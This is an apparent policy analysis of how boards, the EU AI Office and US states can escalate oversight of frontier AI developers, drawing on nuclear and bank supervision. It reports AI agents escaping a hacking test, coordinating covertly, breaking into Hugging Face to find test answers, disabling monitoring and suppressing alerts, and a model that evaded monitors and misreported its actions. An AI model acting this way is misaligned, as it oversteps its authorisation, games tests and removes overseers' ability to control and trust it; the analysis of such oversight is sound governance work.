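In March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of a FirstEnergy nuclear reactor. Boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but warned that the estimate was very uncertain. The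 plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the company about $640 million.

The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not understand what these signs meant or fully report them. The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Rewarding a good record with lighter supervision is risky because the record may be good only because nobody has looked closely.

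The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown was a major reason for the delay, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC had first asked the operator to justify a delay, but its staff ended up having to defend the agency's own deadline by explaining why 31 December was any safer than 1 January.

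In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected most of this. He said the staff had unanimously agreed that the short delay raised no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be of the size and type they had predicted. He considered it unfair to judge the staff by the corrosion, which they had not known about. He accepted that they should have documented their reasons sooner and understood the extra precautions better.

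Meserve was right that the hole does not prove the staff misjudged the cracks. But GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate, though too low, still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. The NRC also had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so its staff borrowed guidance meant for changes to operating licences. More importantly, the estimate could cover only the dangers the staff had thought of. The hidden nozzles were a reason to inspect soon, even if nobody could say what inspectors would find.

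### Fixed triggers and discretion

With a fixed trigger, supervisors only have to defend the measurement, which is usually easier than defending a decision to escalate. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had discretion to act sooner, but spent the time gathering evidence or negotiating.

Discretion is still necessary, because any fixed list will miss some dangers. No capital rule would have alerted a supervisor to the risk from depositors who all knew one another and could withdraw their money by phone. A supervisor with discretion can respond to such a problem on the day it becomes apparent. In practice, however, supervisors have tended to use discretion more to delay action than to speed it up.

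Companies can also manipulate a trigger once they know what it measures. In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank was breaching its own limit on interest-rate risk, so it changed its assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, which lowered the reported risk without changing the real risk. A company could do the same with a regulator's trigger if it controlled the calculation. Discretion has a similar problem. FirstEnergy, for example, supplied much of the evidence that persuaded the NRC to wait.

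The rule for critically undercapitalised banks combines the two approaches well. Closure is the default, and a supervisor who wants to do something else must document the reasons, get a second agency to agree, and repeat both steps 90 days later. The NRC's bulletin also had a default date, but the staff could agree to a later one without a second agency's consent, and they went more than a year without documenting their reasons. An AI law could apply the bank rule to steps less drastic than closure. For example, if a model failed a safeguard test, its release might stop automatically until the overseer published reasons for letting it proceed and a second body agreed.

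### What an AI trigger would have to measure

An overseer of frontier developers would need at least four kinds of measurement:

- what a model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, which is the usual subject of capability thresholds
- how well its safeguards withstand people who try to defeat them
- how much it can affect, including how many people use it and what systems it can control during internal use
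- how far the overseer can trust the evidence for the other three

Capital works as a single number because all of a bank's losses are in dollars. A bank that loses $3 on property and $2 on bonds has lost $5 of capital. Adding a model's score on a biology test to its score on a hacking test doesn't produce a meaningful total. The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to count, but it doesn't measure the model's safeguards, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

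If an overseer expressed every AI risk as a probability of disaster, as the NRC does with core damage, the estimate would be mostly guesswork. The NRC has decades of records on how reactor parts fail, and GAO's consultants still thought the uncertainty in the Davis-Besse estimate was large enough to make its value questionable. GAO could also test its early indicators against nearly 300 failed banks. There is no comparable set of AI disasters to show which test score comes before trouble, so any threshold would depend largely on judgement.

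A low test score may mean that a model is safe, but it may also mean that the testers did not find the best way to draw out its abilities, or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. A bank's capital figures can be wrong too, but its loans do not change in response to being examined.

AI overseers would do better to track several measures separately, and let the worst one decide the response, than to rely on a single score. Banks' capital ratios already work this way, and the reactor matrix is similar. The overseer should also count missing evidence as a bad result. If a developer had not tested its model for a dangerous ability, or had tested only an earlier version, the overseer could bring in outside testers for that reason alone. Under a similar rule, inspectors would have gone to look at the 24 nozzles at Davis-Besse that nobody could see in 2000.

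## What can a board or safety committee do short of dismissing the chief executive?

A board can bring in outside testers or hold back a risky model without waiting for lawmakers to create a regulator. OpenAI had no settled procedure for such steps in 2023, but it now has a committee of directors with explicit authority over releases. Anthropic relies on a trust that chooses directors but has no direct authority over any model.

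### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists those made to California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes closely matching terms.

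The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. An investor would therefore find it hard to argue that a director broke a duty by delaying a profitable model on safety grounds.

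The foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the most important intermediate power. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee can therefore respond to dangers the thresholds don't measure, much as a bank supervisor can use discretion when a bank's capital still looks healthy.

The committee had a similar power before the restructuring. OpenAI (2025) wrote in February that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The agreements with the states made the power harder to take away. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court hears disputes about it.

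The extent of the power is less clear. The memorandum provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the company needs approval before every release, an unsure committee can withhold it, but if the committee only has a veto, a release goes ahead unless the directors spot a problem and act in time. OpenAI has not published the contract. The committee's authority also rests on a September 2024 board resolution, which was still not public when Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) examined the arrangement.

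### How the committee has used its power

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified about its record in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

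This is the best evidence so far that directors can use an intermediate power over a frontier developer without losing their seats. It also suggests that a mild step can have some force. Because a model's release depends on the committee's final review, an unanswered question briefly delays the release, which gives managers a reason to answer quickly.

But the public still does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and some of the delays may have come before the 2025 agreements. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

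### Risks before release

Power over releases does not prevent harm that a model causes while the company is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

Managers had several chances to stop the tests. According to Not For Private Gain's report, staff noticed agents using an improvised message board in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The company realised its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging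 Face disclosed the attack.

A temporary limit on internal use would have been a proportionate response to the June or July warnings. The committee probably had the authority to impose one, because its remit covers model development as well as deployment. However, the agreements explicitly mention only halting releases. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

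OpenAI's managers restricted internal work after the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that they deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking ability. By September, a model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring every internal use that involved tools.

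An evaluation that blocks internal use until the model passes is an automatic trigger, but the company runs the evaluation and can change it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, allows continued internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not give the committee a part in that judgement. The committee sees material changes to the framework "for oversight".

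### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first Astra model, on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the critical threshold for hacking, and the release came with conditions. OpenAI had announced earlier that only a group of testers would initially have access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of how it reported its actions. The model had been due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the next month (Kanchwala,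 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

Management appears to have made this decision. OpenAI presented it as the company's own choice, a manager explained it, and there is no public sign that the committee ordered it. This would fit the usual procedure under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in which an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. Kolter testified four months before this decision, so his testimony cannot show who made it.

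The committee may still have influenced the decision, because executives who expect it to refuse a release have a reason to withdraw the model first. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a strong sanction should work this way. But OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so its managers might have withdrawn the model anyway. The episode is clearer evidence that a frontier developer can give up a major release because of a hazard, even when nobody has broken a rule, without a revolt like the one in 2023.

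An independent committee might have wanted more testing before the earlier release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra was better aligned than the previous model but harder to monitor through its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model and continued to investigate, which may have been reasonable because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A committee could have made the release conditional on an outside test of the monitoring, but the public does not know whether one considered doing so.

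### Directors who oversee themselves

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. In October 2025 Kolter was the only exception, and the agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second. It chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring, counts two foundation-only directors out of 11.

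The overlap weakens the foundation's power to remove the company's directors, because the other nine foundation directors would be judging themselves or their colleagues. To replace someone on the company's board, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to make a majority.

The committee is somewhat better protected because its chair cannot sit on the company's board, though the agreements do not bar its other members from doing so. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict but does not remove it.

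Some directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo, the only director who kept his seat after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

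The foundation also has a financial reason to prefer faster releases. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and nearly $200 billion by September 2026. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to give away in a year. It will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain warned that this incentive might bias the committee's release decisions. The rule about considering only the mission should prevent that, but it is hard to enforce when nobody states the financial motive.

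### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of conflicted directors by changing who chooses them. When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the company said the trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. That number was to grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years.

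This design gives the Trust no power to order a test or halt a release. The company has to notify it of actions that could significantly alter the business, but trustees who think a model is dangerous can only warn the board and, if that fails, replace the directors the Trust elected. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework left decisions about deploying a model to the chief executive and another company officer. Trustees who want to stop one model might therefore have to replace directors, which is a much bigger step than halting a release and probably a slower one.

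Stockholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required majority rises as the Trust gains the power to elect more directors, but the announcement did not give the percentages. This provision lets investors correct a trust that behaves foolishly, but it also makes the trustees' authority depend partly on the people whose financial interests they are supposed to resist. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both Anthropic and OpenAI as preparing for stock market listings, which could change who the stockholders are.

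OpenAI's committee has direct power over a model but consists of directors who may also serve the company. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but act indirectly, through the directors they elect. Anthropic's board could combine these advantages by letting a committee of Trust-elected directors halt a release. It would not need to change the Trust, since boards routinely delegate powers to committees.

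### Nine steps a board could take

The table lists board-level steps roughly from mildest to most severe, with the body that can take each one at OpenAI.

| Step | Who holds it at OpenAI | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Either board; the safety committee | The committee's requests for data delayed several models |
| Independent investigation | Either board | A law firm's review after the 2023 dismissal |
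| Outside audit | Either board; management can also invite assessors | Four outside groups signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 |
| Conditions on a release | The safety committee; management | Limited access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, apparently management's choice |
| Hold on a release | The safety committee; management | Two formal requests by the committee; GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently by management |
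| Limits on internal use | Management; probably the safety committee | Management's pauses in August 2026 |
| Pay consequences | The company's board, through a compensation committee | None known |
| Transfer of a manager's authority | The company's board | None known |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | The company's board, whose members the foundation appoints | November 2023, reversed four days later |

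Anthropic's board has general authority over all nine steps under ordinary corporate law. The Trust can influence these steps only through the directors it elects.

The order is approximate, because holding back a flagship model may cost a company far more than cutting an executive's bonus. Conditions, holds and limits on internal use suit hazard-based escalation, while changes to pay or authority suit conduct-based escalation.

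Outside audit has developed quickly but is still weak. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Two months later OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For a board, it matters at least as much that assessors can report directly to it and investigate what it asks them to.

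Withholding pay is the least developed step. OpenAI's agreements with the states require a compensation committee of independent directors, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it existed. The company's board could make part of each senior manager's pay depend on accurate safety reports, and withhold that part if an auditor found that the manager had concealed a test result. This would probably have little effect on Altman, who has more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. It might work better on managers whose wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares they have yet to receive.

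Transferring authority would be more useful if a board distrusted a particular executive but feared the effects of dismissal. For example, the board could move the final decision on safety recommendations from OpenAI's leadership to the safety committee. The chief executive would keep the job, and employees would keep their shares and colleagues. The board could reverse the transfer after a year of accurate reporting.

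### Dependence on investors and management

The usual objection to relying on directors is that they need investors' support to keep their seats and management's help to know what is going on. The evidence from OpenAI only partly supports the point about investors.

Investors cannot easily remove OpenAI's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 analysis, removing one requires a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders, and shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation held 26% of the shares at the restructuring. If votes follow shareholdings and the foundation opposes a removal, it would take about 90% of all other shares to succeed (66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points). The foundation would then choose the replacement. Shareholders have no vote on who sits on the foundation's board.

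Investors can still pressure a company in other ways, such as refusing to finance it, and in 2023 informal pressure was enough. Competition adds to that pressure. OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, and OpenAI went ahead with the pause anyway. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. So a developer can bear the expense of caution when its managers agree to it. The committee is not known to have imposed a large expense that managers opposed, and a stock market listing would make that harder.

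A more serious problem is that overseers depend on management for facts. Kolter may attend meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that directors regularly receive and anything else they are given about safety. That protects him from being left out, but it does not help if managers keep the whole board uninformed. Senior staff can also receive false assurances, as Mira Murati testified.

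A committee can underestimate risk when managers withhold test findings. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious flaw and that the company's testers find 80% of the flaws. If managers pass on every finding, a model with a clean report still has a 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or 2.2%, chance of a serious flaw. If they pass on only half, the chance is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90), or 6.3%, which is nearly three times as high, but the committee sees the same clean report.

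The committee would need its own staff to check the company's work. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. The committee therefore relies heavily on the company's own specialists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team of specialists that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

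The California memorandum already obliges the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could ask for a small team of engineers who answer to the safety committee and have direct access to test results and internal monitoring. The directors who sit on both boards would have to vote for this, but they could do so without accusing any manager of misconduct.

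## What steps can the EU and US states take against a developer?

Public authorities can act against a developer without first persuading its directors. The European Union has a wider range of powers than the US states, from requesting documents to ordering a model withdrawn from sale, though by early December 2026 its regulator was known to have used only the mildest of them. US states can issue subpoenas, file lawsuits and enforce new transparency laws, but none of those laws lets an official restrict a model. Both the EU and the states had to respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

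### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

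The main steps are in Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online.

| Step | What has to come first |
|---|---|
| Expert alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | Nothing; the AI Office may hold one before it requests information, access or corrective measures |
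| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance, and states its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | The AI Office consults the member states' AI Board, and either finds the information it has gathered insufficient or is investigating a systemic risk |
| Required mitigations (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
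| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The developer offers them during a structured dialogue |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission finds an intentional or negligent breach, after giving the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. At least a simple majority of the panel must support a qualified alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). An alert permits the Commission to act but does not require it to. The Commission can also investigate a developer without an alert.

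If the AI Office only wants to check whether a developer has obeyed the Act, it must ask for information and find the answers inadequate before it can conduct an evaluation. Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend this order. If the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can start with an evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, which may include the source code, the computers that host the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the tests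 and prepare its next model for them.

Independent evaluators may be hard to find. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the four groups that agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models, though they are among the most experienced in the field.

Under the rules on corrective measures, the Commission can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised concerns. The rules set no such condition for ordering a model's withdrawal, a far more drastic measure. The wording therefore appears to let the Commission restrict a dangerous model without waiting for a full evaluation, though a court would probably expect strong evidence because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

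Required mitigations are a form of hazard-based escalation. The AI Act calls all the corrective measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. Article 93 does not set conditions for ending a restriction, so the Commission would have to include them in each request.

A developer can avoid a request by offering commitments. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, which gives the developer a reason to offer them early. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

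The EU can fine a developer for its conduct, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies to any developer with a turnover above €500 million. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This procedure suits disputes about past conduct but is much too slow to stop a dangerous release.

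The implementing regulation also lets the Commission issue a provisional order to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the developer appears to have broken the Act.

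This condition means the Commission can use its fastest power only in response to a developer's conduct. If a developer followed every rule and reported that its new model had a dangerous ability, the Commission could not issue a provisional order and would have to make a request under Article 93 instead. A developer might also challenge a provisional order because none of the articles in the table mentions such orders. The Commission would then have to persuade a court that a regulation about procedure could create such a strong power.

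### First use of the EU's powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says they went to more than 30 developers.

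In October, Euronews reported that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about particular incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The request to OpenAI concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the one to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent the requests. It therefore took the lower steps in order, from voluntary disclosure to a request backed by fines.

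No evaluation, restriction or fine is known to have followed by early December. The AI Office may be preparing for evaluations, since it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It is unclear whether the office has enough technical staff to examine several developers at once. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

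The whistleblower channel could be especially useful because the EU has depended heavily on what developers choose to tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its availability on the market, but the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The Commission might be able to require mitigations in such a case, but Article 93 gives it no explicit power to limit internal use.

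### Three state laws without a power over models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law specifically for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The table also draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

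| Law | In force from | Main duties | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
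| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

These state laws provide the lower part of an enforcement pyramid, with reports and audits at the base and fines above them. None of them lets an official require a particular safeguard, delay a release, limit internal use or withdraw a model. A developer could publish an alarming test result, comply with its own framework and still release the model. Some bills in Congress would override these laws.

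A dispute over OpenAI's recent models shows another weakness. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026 by then releasing models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers.

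OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI skipped the assessment most relevant to what had just happened at Hugging Face.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 leaves it "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". In Ayres and Braithwaite's version of enforced self-regulation, the state ratifies each firm's rules before they become binding. Without that ratification, a developer fined for breaking a demanding rule may replace it with an easier one.

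### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, and OpenAI announced it publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to the test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or software.

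The direct damage was therefore modest. Officials worried more about how often OpenAI was losing control of its agents. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators that more than 80 such incidents had occurred during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public. In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents in internal use had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

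### How officials responded

Nobody planned the official response as a sequence. The table puts the main steps in order.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step | Legal basis | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter asking OpenAI to keep evidence and stop certain tests | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and privacy laws | No joint lawsuit known |
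| 24 August | EU AI Office | First information requests | Article 91 of the AI Act | No later step known |
| September | California | Investigation, then a subpoena on 30 September | The attorney general's investigative powers | Led to the lawsuit in November |
| 28 September | Florida | Request for a court order limiting development | A lawsuit over ChatGPT's safety | No ruling known |
| By 2 November | Delaware | Investigative subpoena | Probably its supervision of OpenAI's nonprofit | No findings known |
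| 16 November | California | Lawsuit | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Pending |

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 colleagues signed the first letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked the company to stop every internal evaluation that prompts a model to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run such tests "in a controlled and responsible way". The letter could not compel OpenAI to stop anything, but the signatories warned that a court might penalise the company for failing to keep evidence.

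The attorneys general were right to say what would end the restriction they wanted, but they should not have asked OpenAI to stop hacking tests, which a developer needs to find out whether a model is dangerous. If OpenAI had complied fully, it might have known less about Astra before releasing it in September. Asking OpenAI to run the tests only in an environment that outsiders had checked would have dealt with most of the risk and still let the company learn what the tests could show.

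Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, signed that letter and then acted on his own, asking a state court in Highlands County on 28 September for an order against OpenAI (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The order would bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards (Wheatley, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, 2026).

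Uthmeier had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, alleging that ChatGPT was an unsafe product that had helped people commit violent crimes. His new request combined limits on frontier research with demands about children's data and how OpenAI describes its products. A judge would have to consider very different kinds of evidence for each. OpenAI replied that it had announced three days earlier that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

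Delaware's Department of Justice has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Delaware was one of two states that obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025, so it has a direct interest in whether those commitments worked. It probably also has a stronger claim to investigate the company than most of the states that signed the August letter.

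California, which obtained the other set of commitments, went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. At the end of the month he served a subpoena for more details about the security of OpenAI's models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

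The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

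Bonta brought the case under two general laws, not under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk. These laws don't closely match the case of an escaped AI model, but they let a judge order a company to change its practices, which a fine under SB 53 would not require.

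The likely penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million customers misled by a false safety statement, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

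Private groups have used the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with Public Citizen and two other organisations, asks a San Francisco court for orders against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. It covers incidents at several developers, which partly addresses OpenAI's objection to being singled out.

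### Was the response proportionate?

California's steps were proportionate on the whole because the state escalated in response to OpenAI's conduct. Bonta's office first investigated and demanded documents, and it sued only after concluding that OpenAI was withholding what the office needed. If a court finds that OpenAI did cooperate, as the company maintains, the lawsuit will look premature. The EU was even more cautious and spent the autumn on the first compulsory step.

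The responses were uncoordinated, though. In a planned sequence, authorities would normally establish the facts before imposing restrictions. Here, just 13 days after OpenAI announced the attack, 15 states asked it to stop a whole class of tests. Florida then sought the broadest restriction while California and the EU were still gathering information. Each authority also wanted something different from OpenAI. Better isolation might have satisfied the states that signed the letter, but it would not have met Florida's demand for independent safeguards.

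Some overlap between authorities is useful, because a developer that won over one attorney general would still have to deal with the others. The campaign groups' lawsuit resembles the right to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give a third party. But they also wanted that third party to see everything the regulator sees. The campaign groups don't have that access, and even California says it cannot get full answers.

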